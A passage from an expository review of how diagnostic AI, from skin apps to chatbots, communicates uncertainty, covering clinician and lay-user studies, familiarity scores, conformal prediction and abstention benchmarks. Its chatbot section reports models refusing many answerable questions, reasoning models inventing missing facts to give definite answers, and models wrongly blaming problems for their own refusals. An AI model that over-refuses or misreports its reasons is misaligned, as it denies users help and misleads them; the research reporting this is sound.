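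The clinicians handled their first three cases alone and the next six with an AI that scored how likely each condition was. For about half of them, the AI withheld all of its wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The researchers then compared decisions about those conditions.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
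| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the number of needed treatments that clinicians missed. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the AI deferred than when they had no AI. Clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed, but it wouldn't obviously explain why only missed treatments increased.

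Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers to you" to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though every clinician in that group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the displayed scores may have drawn attention away from the conditions without one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

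A home user who checks ten moles could make the same mistake. If the app rates nine of them low risk and declines to rate the tenth, the user could assume the tenth is harmless too. Lay users have less training than these clinicians, and few apps would make them tick a box first. But lay users aren't choosing between treatments, so the effect may be much larger or smaller.

Patients sometimes read an unclear result as a good one. *Heterogeneity in the psychosocial and behavioral responses* describes women with cancer of the womb lining and suspected Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. Their genetic tests had neither confirmed the syndrome nor ruled it out. Many of the women who took this as a negative result felt happy and relieved, and most of them thought their risk of future cancer was average or low. Those who understood that it was inconclusive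 were more likely to feel frustrated, disappointed or angry. The paper also cites a study by Grover, Stoffel and colleagues in which 48% of people with suspected Lynch syndrome underestimated their risk.

So the women who understood the result correctly tended to feel worse about it. A developer who chooses the refusal message that leaves people calmest could be choosing one that people misunderstand.

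### Worry and drastic action

Other patients react to uncertainty by doing too much. Genetic tests sometimes find a variant of uncertain significance, a change in a gene whose effect on disease risk is unknown. This resembles a "cannot assess" result, because the laboratory has a usable sample but can't interpret what it found. US guidelines advise against basing treatment on such a result. Of the variants that laboratories later reclassify, about 89% turn out to be harmless or probably harmless.

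Nunez, Govind and colleagues examined the records of 326 women in Florida who had cancer in one breast and could have had just the tumour removed (*Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, 2026). Of the 91 with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 (15%) of the 235 with a negative result. After adjusting for age, cancer stage and other factors, the researchers estimated that an uncertain result roughly doubled the odds of having both breasts removed instead of just the tumour, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 4.4 times.

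Other differences between the women could explain some of this. For example, eight of those who had both breasts removed had an uncertain variant in a known breast cancer gene, and seven of the eight had a significant family history. Two broader studies by Kurian and colleagues had found no such difference in surgery. Nunez and colleagues see their result as a reason for further research.

The evidence on worry is also mixed. *Return of individual research results from genomic research* summarises a study of 107 women in which worry about cancer fell significantly only after a negative result. In a study listed in *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, women with an uncertain variant were no more anxious or confused than women whose test found nothing, but only 10 had an uncertain variant.

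Research on heart monitors has mostly measured reactions to warnings. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, 32 of 76 people (42%) reported anxiety about an irregular heart rate notification from their Apple Watch. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), led by Lindsey Rosman, covered 172 patients who already had atrial fibrillation, about half of whom had a wearable device. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Heart rate monitoring*, one in five of the device users felt intense fear and anxiety after such warnings, and a similar share routinely contacted their doctors about abnormal ECGs. These figures may overstate the worry an inconclusive result would cause, because it is less alarming than a warning.

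Even an unremarkable ECG can frighten someone who tries to interpret it alone. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who had chest pain, read too much into his unremarkable watch ECGs, panicked and ended up in an emergency consultation.

### How many people go on to seek care?

Many people don't follow up even when a device warns them directly. In a large Apple study that Joule describes, the watch detected a possible irregular rhythm in 2,161 people and the app asked them to book a telemedicine visit; 945 (44%) had one. In a similar study of Huawei watches, which *Wearable health monitoring* summarises, 262 of 424 people (62%) followed up with a health provider. Some of the others may have seen a doctor without the researchers knowing, particularly in the Apple study, where the 44% counts only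 the study's own visits.

In the earlier example with 1,000 photos, the detector that catches 40% of unlisted diseases cut the total penalty from 264 to about 201, assuming that everyone it correctly refused sought care. With these rates, the total would be about 231 if 62% of them sought care and about 246 if 44% did. Abstaining would still be better than answering everyone, but its advantage would shrink by roughly half to three-quarters. The true share who seek care could be even lower, because a refusal sounds less urgent than a heart warning.

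Seeking care also has downsides for people who turn out to be well. International Business Times reports on a review of 264 patients whom doctors evaluated in connection with Apple Watch findings. Only 30 (11.4%) were diagnosed with a heart condition that the researchers were looking for and that called for action. Of the 41 patients who had received an abnormal pulse alert, six received such a diagnosis.

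### Should a refusal come with a best guess?

An app could soften a refusal by naming the closest match anyway. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with wildlife photos in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photos from motion-triggered cameras showed an animal. The AI's confidence had been too low for it to decide on any of these photos, and the researchers chose the set so that its guesses were right exactly half the time. Each participant saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both the note and the guess.

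Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. Adding the AI's guess made them less accurate on average. When the guess appeared alone and was wrong, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Wrong guesses hurt participants' accuracy more than right guesses helped it, because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same pictures. When the AI was right, its guess changed few answers because most participants already agreed with it. When it was wrong, more of them were undecided or had the right answer, so the guess could mislead them. Participants also followed the AI more often when they were less sure of their own judgement.

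This is a reason to avoid messages like "We can't assess this photo, but it looks most like an ordinary mole." Lay users are often unsure about their skin, so the second half of that message could easily outweigh the first.

The plain note may help less with consumer diagnosis. Bondi and colleagues think it worked by making people look harder at a difficult picture. An untrained person can spot a distant gazelle by looking harder, but can't tell that way whether a mole is cancerous. The researchers doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks and users. They tested only a simple note that the AI had deferred, and suggest that more detailed information about its uncertainty might help people more.

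## Do on-screen confidence scores help lay users?

An app can display its diagnosis with a confidence score instead of refusing a photo, and let the user decide how much to rely on it. But "confidence" could mean either prediction confidence or familiarity with that kind of photo, and an app can assign melanoma a 98% prediction confidence for a photo unlike anything in its training data.

This happens with working models. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin image with a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score, the paper's name for a familiarity score, of only 11. A user who saw only the melanoma score would think the app was almost certain, but the low reliability score is a reason not to put much weight on it.

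| | Familiar photo | Unfamiliar photo |
|---|---|---|
| High prediction confidence | The answer is probably right, if the app is accurate on in-scope photos | The percentage means little, however high it is |
| Low prediction confidence | Two or more listed conditions probably look alike | The right condition may not be on the list at all |

### What a familiarity score did to trust

In 2021, Park and colleagues tested a familiarity score from 0 to 100 on 192 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They computed the score from a detector's raw distance, using the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs. They spread distances inside the threshold over scores from 90 to 100, and distances beyond it over scores from 90 down to 0.

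Suppose familiar photos have distances from 10 up to a threshold of 30. On the most natural reading of the paper, a photo at 20 scores 95 and a photo at 30 scores 90. Beyond the threshold the score falls nine times as fast, so a photo at 32 scores 81, one at 40 scores 45, and anything past 50 scores 0.

Few users could guess from the screen that a score of 81, which looks like a good exam mark, means the detector would reject the photo. A score of 95 is also less reassuring than it looks, because any unfamiliar photo that the detector misses scores at least 90. Mahalanobis distance missed about 90% of the images in the second skin-tumour dataset, so those images would have scored at least 90, even though the model was less accurate on that dataset. If developers scaled Lai and colleagues' detector in the same way, about three-quarters of the photos of unknown skin diseases would score at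 least 90.

Each participant judged 24 scenarios based on skin photos, lung sounds and motion recordings. Half of the scenarios showed the input and the model's result, and the other half also showed the familiarity score. The screen always gave the model's accuracy as 90%. The inputs were split evenly between familiar ones with high scores and unfamiliar ones with low scores. The results were split evenly between positive and negative. Participants reported how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

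The table gives the size of the score's effect as a correlation, *r*. Researchers usually call an *r* of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Scenarios | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to decide |
|---|---|---|
| High score, familiar input | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Low score, unfamiliar input | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Positive result | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Negative result | 0.39 | 0.10 |

People trusted results more when the score was high than when it was low. The effect was largest for photos (0.44) and smallest for motion recordings (0.36), which participants saw as a graph and probably found harder to interpret.

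Participants also learned something about which inputs the model could handle. After the scenarios for each type of data, they saw five examples and picked the ones they expected to score highly. The researchers graded each person's picks by dividing the number of examples that were both picked and correct by the number that were either picked or correct. Someone who picked all three correct examples and one wrong one would get 3/4, or 0.75. The average was 0.75 for photos, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion.

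### Did the score make people safer?

Park and colleagues conclude that the score helped people trust results only when they should. But its largest effect was to increase trust in high-scoring results, which is only safe if unfamiliar inputs rarely get high scores. The researchers ensured this in the experiment by giving every unfamiliar input a low score. In a real app, many photos of diseases not on the app's list would score above 90, and the score would then make users more likely to believe a wrong diagnosis.

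The scores always matched the inputs, so it is also hard to tell how much participants relied on the score and how much on their own impression of the input. Park and colleagues suggest that future studies assign scores at random to separate the two.

Another problem with the question about medical decisions is that someone who becomes less willing to act on a result may decide not to see a doctor. If an app displays "melanoma" with a low familiarity score, the percentage is unreliable, but the spot still needs a doctor's attention. The score affected decisions most when results were positive, so people could skip the doctor fairly often for this reason. To prevent false reassurance, a low score needs to make people doubt a negative result, but the score affected decisions least when results were negative.

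The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants knew the photos and recordings were not their own. The sample description also contains an error, since the 155 men and 67 women it lists add up to 222 people, not 192.

### Does a better introduction help?

Ventura and colleagues tested whether people would use a familiarity score better after a fuller introduction to the system. They recruited 418 UK adults of varied ages and regions, two-thirds of whom had a university degree. Each participant judged 15 dermatoscope images on a screen that also showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

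For each case, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus. Before the task, five groups received different introductions.

| Group | What the introduction included |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions the model was confident about |
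| Negative examples | Two predictions the model was not confident about |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the model's output |

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the share of the 15 predictions that were correct. They conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only for case-by-case ratings. Disclosure had no clear effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as how readily they trust technology.

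The effect on case-by-case ratings was not very consistent. With the same allowances, the limitations group differed significantly from the low-information group on trust in three of the six benchmarks and on estimated accuracy in four. The limitations group also trusted the predictions more, rating their trust at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the low-information group.

Learning about limitations may not be what raised the ratings. The low-information group saw no example predictions, which could explain part of the difference. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison because it received the same introduction as the limitations group, without the demonstration, and these two groups did not differ significantly. By contrast, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a 500-person experiment on chatbots, found that a detailed warning about the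 risks lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

Another weakness of the calibration measure is that it averages each person's ratings over the 15 cases. If 70% of the predictions were correct, someone who rated every case 70 would seem perfectly calibrated, even if they ignored the reliability score. The average trust rating was in fact 70, and no group's average differed significantly from the share of correct predictions it had seen. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence.

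The researchers also report that the set of 15 cases participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched the benchmarks, while the introduction explained about 3%. They suggest that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But most of the benchmarks also changed from one set to another, so the match could vary even if participants noticed nothing. If everyone rated every case 70, people who saw a set with 70% accuracy would seem well calibrated and people who saw one with 50% accuracy would not. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation and the introduction a further 5%.

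Practice did not seem to help either. Trust fell by about 3 points out of 100 over the 15 cases, but the drop was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the introductions. Their statistical models gave no reliable estimates of how calibration changed over time. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. Many people who use a skin app at home may likewise never learn whether a mole the app cleared was harmless.

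### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues found that a familiarity score moved trust in the intended direction, while Ventura and colleagues found little evidence that people could use such a score well. Both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons.

| | Park and colleagues | Ventura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Results with and without a familiarity score | Five introductions, all followed by the same scores |
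| Other information on screen | The model's result and its stated accuracy | A melanoma score and a saliency map |
| Familiarity score | Clearly high or clearly low | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |
| Main outcome | Trust and willingness to make a decision | Distance between ratings and measures of accuracy |

Everyone in the Ventura study saw the reliability score, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. They also had to weigh the score against other information, and the researchers deliberately included cases where the indicators conflicted. Participants in Park and colleagues' study had far less other information to weigh against the familiarity score. A score can change how much people trust an answer without making their trust match the model's accuracy.

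Neither study tested the most dangerous case, where an app gives a high familiarity score to a disease missing from its list. Park and colleagues never paired an unfamiliar input with a high score. Ventura and colleagues used only moles and melanomas, the two conditions their model had learned.

Even people with medical training don't always use such scores well. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The uncertainty score was low for half of these wrong predictions, so the score itself was sometimes misleading.

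The researchers then highlighted which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This tended to lower the experts' confidence in wrong predictions when uncertainty was high, but had mixed effects when it was low. The study is very small, and lay users would probably benefit less from the highlighting because interpreting it requires knowing what a normal cell looks like.

### Listing several possible conditions

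An app can also show uncertainty by listing more than one condition. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the correct condition a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version of the method.

Developers set aside some photos with known diagnoses that they did not use for training. For each photo, they calculate $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct condition. A large value means that the model gave the correct condition little chance. If developers have 99 such photos and want the list to be right 90% of the time, they sort the 99 values and use the 90th smallest as a cutoff, $\hat\lambda$. The prediction set for a new photo $x$ is then

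$$C(x) = \{\,c : 1 - p_c(x) \le \hat\lambda\,\}$$

If the cutoff is 0.85, the app lists every condition with a probability of at least 15%. For a photo with probabilities of 52% for an ordinary mole, 47% for a keratosis and 1% for melanoma, it lists the mole and the keratosis. If the mole has a probability of 98%, the app lists only the mole.

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, its own value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct condition is on the list. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, here 10%, this gives the guarantee

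$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

$X$ is a new photo and $Y$ is its correct diagnosis. Statisticians call this share the coverage of the sets, which is different from the coverage of an app that abstains. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer lists.

### When the guarantee lapses

The argument about ranks fails if the new photo comes from a different source. According to *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022), lists designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time on a collection of everyday images that differed from the original data. This rate tends to fall further with methods that produce shorter lists.

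*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports the same problem in images of tissue samples. The guarantee held for images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data but failed for images from two others. It held again after the researchers recalculated the cutoff with 1,000 images from the new hospitals. It also failed when only the mix of diagnoses changed.

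A new cutoff would not help with an unlisted disease, because the set can never contain the correct condition. If 200 of 1,000 users have unlisted conditions and the sets contain the correct condition for the promised 90% of the other 800, only 720 users, or 72%, get a set that contains their condition. The developer may still advertise 90%. The set can also look very certain. The photo of a Merkel cell carcinoma that the app labelled "ordinary mole, 98%" would produce a set with only one entry.

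The guarantee also holds only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues tested it on dermatoscope images of seven skin conditions and found that the sets met their overall target, but contained the correct diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for the other six conditions, including melanoma. An app could therefore meet a 90% target overall while leaving melanoma off the list in more than 10% of melanoma cases.

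Users could easily misread the 90% as well. Hullman and colleagues point out that even some researchers wrongly describe it as a personalised measure of uncertainty. The figure is how often the method succeeds over many photos, and one person's photo may be much easier or harder than average.

A short list of possible conditions can fail to tell users whether a spot is benign or malignant. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted the seven conditions into these two groups, most prediction sets were uninformative at high coverage targets because they included both. Users who see "benign or malignant" should have the spot checked, but if most people get this result, the app is close to refusing to give anyone an answer.

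### How people used prediction sets on distorted images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets on ordinary people, though not with medical images. The researchers analysed results from 599 US adults, who each labelled 16 pictures of everyday things from a list of 1,000 labels. Twelve of the pictures were out of distribution (OOD) because the researchers had heavily distorted them with blur, snow or frost. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct label.

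One group had no help from AI. A second saw the model's top prediction with its probability, a third saw the top ten predictions with their probabilities, and a fourth saw a prediction set without probabilities. The table gives the share of hard distorted pictures that each group labelled correctly.

| Help from AI | Pictures with smaller sets (about 30 labels) | Pictures with larger sets (about 91 labels) |
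|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Top prediction | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten predictions | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

On these pictures, prediction sets helped more than the model's top answers. But on the pictures with larger sets, people did as well without AI as with prediction sets, and the top answers made them less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions on such pictures may be better. When the distorted pictures were easy, people were correct 80% of the time with prediction sets, compared with 90% with the top prediction and 86% with the top ten.

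This experiment may be too favourable a test of prediction sets. The distortions broke the conditions for the guarantee, but the sets still contained the correct label for nine in ten of the hard distorted pictures that participants saw. Even so, participants often failed to pick it. The correct label was also always one of the 1,000 available, so the experiment did not test anything like a disease missing from the AI's list.

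Participants also had knowledge that most patients lack. Someone choosing between "fox" and "wolf" can often work out which is right by looking at a blurred picture again, but most people can't do the same with "ordinary mole" and "melanoma". *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a more positive experiment, in which people used prediction sets effectively. Its results support sets as an aid for people who can choose among the options.

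The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not seem to notice which display helped them most. Overall, people with prediction sets labelled 66% of pictures correctly, compared with 63% for the top prediction and 41% with no help. Yet all three groups with AI said they would pay similar amounts to keep their display for another round, between $1.70 and $1.84 on average. A developer may therefore learn little about which display works best by asking users which one they prefer.

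### Percentages, frequencies, words and colours

Even an accurate confidence score is of little use if people misunderstand it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient information, objects to statements like "the chance is 10%" because they omit the reference class, the group the 10% refers to. "Melanoma: 98%" omits it too. A user could take it to mean that 98 of every 100 photos with this result show melanoma, or that the app is right about 98% of all photos.

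Natural frequencies make the group explicit by counting people. Suppose 1,000 people use an app and 20 of them have melanoma. The app flags 18 of those 20 and 196 of the other 980. Of the 214 people it flags, 18 (about 8%) have melanoma. A developer could instead report the app's likelihood ratio, which is 4.5 because the app flags 90% of people with melanoma and 20% of those without. Few users could work out the 8% from that ratio.

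*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial of these two formats with medical and psychology students, who had to work out how likely a disease was after one positive test. With natural frequencies, 36.2% got it right, compared with 21.6% for likelihood ratios. The psychology students, who are closer to lay users, showed no clear benefit from natural frequencies. Because most students failed with either format, an app should do the calculation and display the result.

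*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project's review of studies on how lay adults understand health numbers. It found strong evidence that people calculate differences between risks more easily from rates with a fixed base, such as 40 and 25 in 1,000, than from "1 in 25" and "1 in 40". Adding graphics also helped. But most of the evidence on comparing probabilities was weak because too few studies were similar enough to combine.

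A format can also change how large a risk seems. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that "1 in X" does this, as do icon arrays that show only the people affected. An icon array represents each person with a small symbol, so leaving out the unaffected people hides how many there are. The review found much stronger evidence that formats affect perceptions than behaviour. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* states its conclusion about more elaborate designs in its title.

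People interpret verbal risk labels differently. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that common verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* notes that doctors and patients may have different ideas of what "low risk" means, and that a number with a verbal label may be easier to understand. A skin app could therefore add a frequency to "low risk", as long as the company has measured that frequency in people like the user.

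People with low health literacy may need more than health information in a better format. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70 with varying levels of health literacy* compared five ways of describing breast cancer treatments. Women with low health literacy reported more negative feelings than women with high health literacy. Women overall perceived the risks of hormone treatment as higher when they saw no probabilities (7.3) than when they saw a graphic without a description (6.4). But neither the format nor health literacy significantly affected which treatment they said they would choose.

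Colour bands avoid numbers, but they could easily mislead, and nobody seems to have tested them on lay users as a way to display familiarity. If a developer marked every score above 70 green, a photo scoring 81 on Park and colleagues' scale would be marked green even though the detector would reject it. Green could also suggest that the mole is healthy when it only means that the photo looks familiar. A developer who uses colour would need to put the boundary at the detector's threshold and display the band well away from the diagnosis.

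Most of this research covers risks that somebody can estimate, such as the chance of a side effect. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues) reviewed 413 experiments and found that few dealt with deep uncertainty, where nobody can give a meaningful probability. An app is in roughly that position when a photo shows a disease that isn't on its list. If it has never learned what Merkel cell carcinoma looks like, it can't tell the user that "12 in 100 photos like this show Merkel cell carcinoma", however the result is formatted.

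## What changes when the tool is a general-purpose chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has no fixed list of diagnoses. It runs on a large language model, a network that developers train on enormous amounts of text, and often images, to predict the next word. A skin classifier that wasn't trained on Merkel cell carcinoma can't name it, but a chatbot can, because its training text almost certainly described the disease. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such a tool for health information or advice in the past year.

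"Out of distribution" (OOD) is hard to define for a general-purpose chatbot. The leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how far a photo lies from it. A rare disease may also appear often in a model's training text but hardly ever in its training images.

A familiar question can also be unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who says their dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The paper sorts unanswerable questions into six kinds. The health examples and responses in this table are illustrative.

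| Kind of question | Health example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A parent asks for a child's dose but doesn't give the child's weight | Ask for the weight |
| Unclear request | "Is this normal?" with a photo of a whole leg | Ask which mark the user means |
| False assumption | "Moles on the foot are always harmless, so can I ignore mine?" | Correct the assumption |
| No known answer | "Why did I get eczema when my twin didn't?" | Explain that nobody knows |
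| Out-of-date knowledge | "Did the maker recall my sunscreen this week?" | Point to a current source |
| Personal judgement | "Is a scar worth it to be rid of this mole?" | Set out the considerations |

As with skin apps, a photo may also be unusable, or sharp but not enough to settle the question.

A chatbot can ask for missing information, which most skin apps can't do. But its abstention is harder to measure, because it can decline part of a question or answer with a caveat. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including a statement of doubt. They used another language model to sort the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

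A chatbot that isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases can still miss the right one. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models patients' real questions. Most of the diagnoses the models suggested were plausible, but they covered the most likely and most dangerous conditions much less well. When the researchers rewrote the questions in neutral clinical language, the models' lists became shorter and more plausible but left out even more of those conditions. The study measured these omissions against lists generated by other language models, so a missing condition may not be the one the patient had.

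### How often do models decline to answer?

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The share on which a model abstained ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Their written reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this training rewards definite answers too strongly. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have long since replaced, so the scores are out of date.

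Some of the pattern persisted in later models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would abstain when given unsuitable instructions. In the GPT 5.4 family, model size made little difference to the abstention rate, and more reasoning lowered it. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but 2.6% when it could have referred to more than one object. A chatbot with the same weakness might assess the wrong mole in a photo that shows two.

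More recent models abstain much more readily, at least on some tasks. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. But some also declined many questions they could have answered. The table shows results for 41 answerable questions that required a map, as rounded figures per 100 runs.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
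|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 67 | 28 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8 | 72 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 69 | 22 |

General-purpose models face the same trade-off between coverage and selective risk as skin apps. GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it gave far fewer right answers than GPT-6 Sol. The three models that declined most often usually did so after only two or three steps, mostly without opening an image. A health chatbot that behaved this way would send people to a doctor without looking at their photos.

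Frequent refusals are useful only if the chatbot refuses the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced each correct option with a wrong one. This is like showing a skin app a disease that isn't on its list. On average, the models' refusal rate rose by only about 5 percentage points. ChatGPT Astra had one of the largest increases, from 63% to 74%. If 20 of every 100 questions had no correct option, ChatGPT Astra would refuse about 15 of those and about 50 of the other 80, so more than three-quarters of its refusals would be mistaken.

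These newer tests don't cover medicine, and models may behave differently on health questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) adapts the idea to medical exam questions by removing key details or adding misleading options.

### When the wording causes the refusal

A model may also decline because of how a question is worded. Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three small models true-or-false logic problems, then added "unknown" as a third option (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025, revised 2026). Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "cerulean", had a similar effect.

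When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems that the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could solve some of these problems, but many of the refusals may have reflected real difficulty.

The models' explanations were less reliable than their refusals. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem had no answer, they cited the problem at least 94.6% of the time. A chatbot that made this mistake could tell a user that no photo can identify a rash when a dermatologist would recognise it at once.

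The extra option mattered much less on four-option medical exam questions, where accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It also affected larger models less. The finding may therefore apply more to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this mole cancerous?", than to requests for a diagnosis.

Developers can use this sensitivity to wording. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) that describes when not to answer. With this prompt, models correctly declined to answer more often, without wrongly declining much more often. But the researchers doubt that such instructions make a model better at reasoning about what it doesn't know.

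### Asking a model how sure it is

A chatbot can also state its confidence in words or as a number. Unlike a classifier's prediction confidence, this number is part of the text the model generates, so it may have little to do with how often the model is right.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked two models multiple-choice questions about medical images and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. On the easiest of three tests, MedGemma's average confidence was 83% of the maximum when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. Qwen's averages were 98% and 95%.

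The researchers then trained the models to report more realistic numbers. They collected ten answers to each question and counted how many were correct. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $c$, the main penalty in this training averages

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, $c$, equals its probability of being right, $p$. A model that is right three times in ten has an average penalty of 0.57 if it states 90% confidence and 0.21 if it states 30%, so admitting doubt lowers its penalty. The researchers also repeated each question with a black rectangle in place of the image, and trained the models to lower their confidence by as much as their accuracy fell without the image.

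In a simulated clinic, a model made a recommendation only if its confidence reached a threshold of 6. On the hardest test, wrong recommendations per 100 patients fell after training from 76 to 25 for MedGemma and from 80 to 20 for Qwen.

Most of that improvement came from making fewer recommendations. On the hardest test, the confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with AUROCs of 51% and 49%. MedGemma got about 23% of those questions right, so it probably made only about eight correct recommendations alongside the 25 wrong ones. A user who received a recommendation would have had little more reason to trust it than before.

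The results were much better on the easiest test, which came from the same collection as the training questions. There, MedGemma made 71 correct and 3 wrong recommendations per 100 patients, and withheld the other 26. The hardest test differed from the training questions in both source and difficulty, so the study can't show which difference made the scores fail.

When given the black rectangles, both original models described findings that weren't there. Asked which of four infections the picture showed, MedGemma reported a "relatively uniform area of skin discoloration" and chose rubella. Larger models may notice that a picture is blank, but a very dark or blurred photo could be harder to recognize as unusable. A separate check for blur and lighting, as in some skin apps, would catch many such photos before they reached the model.

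### Warnings that are the same for everyone

Chatbots commonly display a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes", which Zhou and colleagues describe as the format used by ChatGPT and Gemini. The notice is the same for every photo, like the disclaimers in skin apps, so it doesn't warn users about a particular case.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that warnings within answers became rarer between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 common health questions and 1,500 medical images, including 500 skin photos, and submitted each one three times to every suitable model. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included an explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't replace one.

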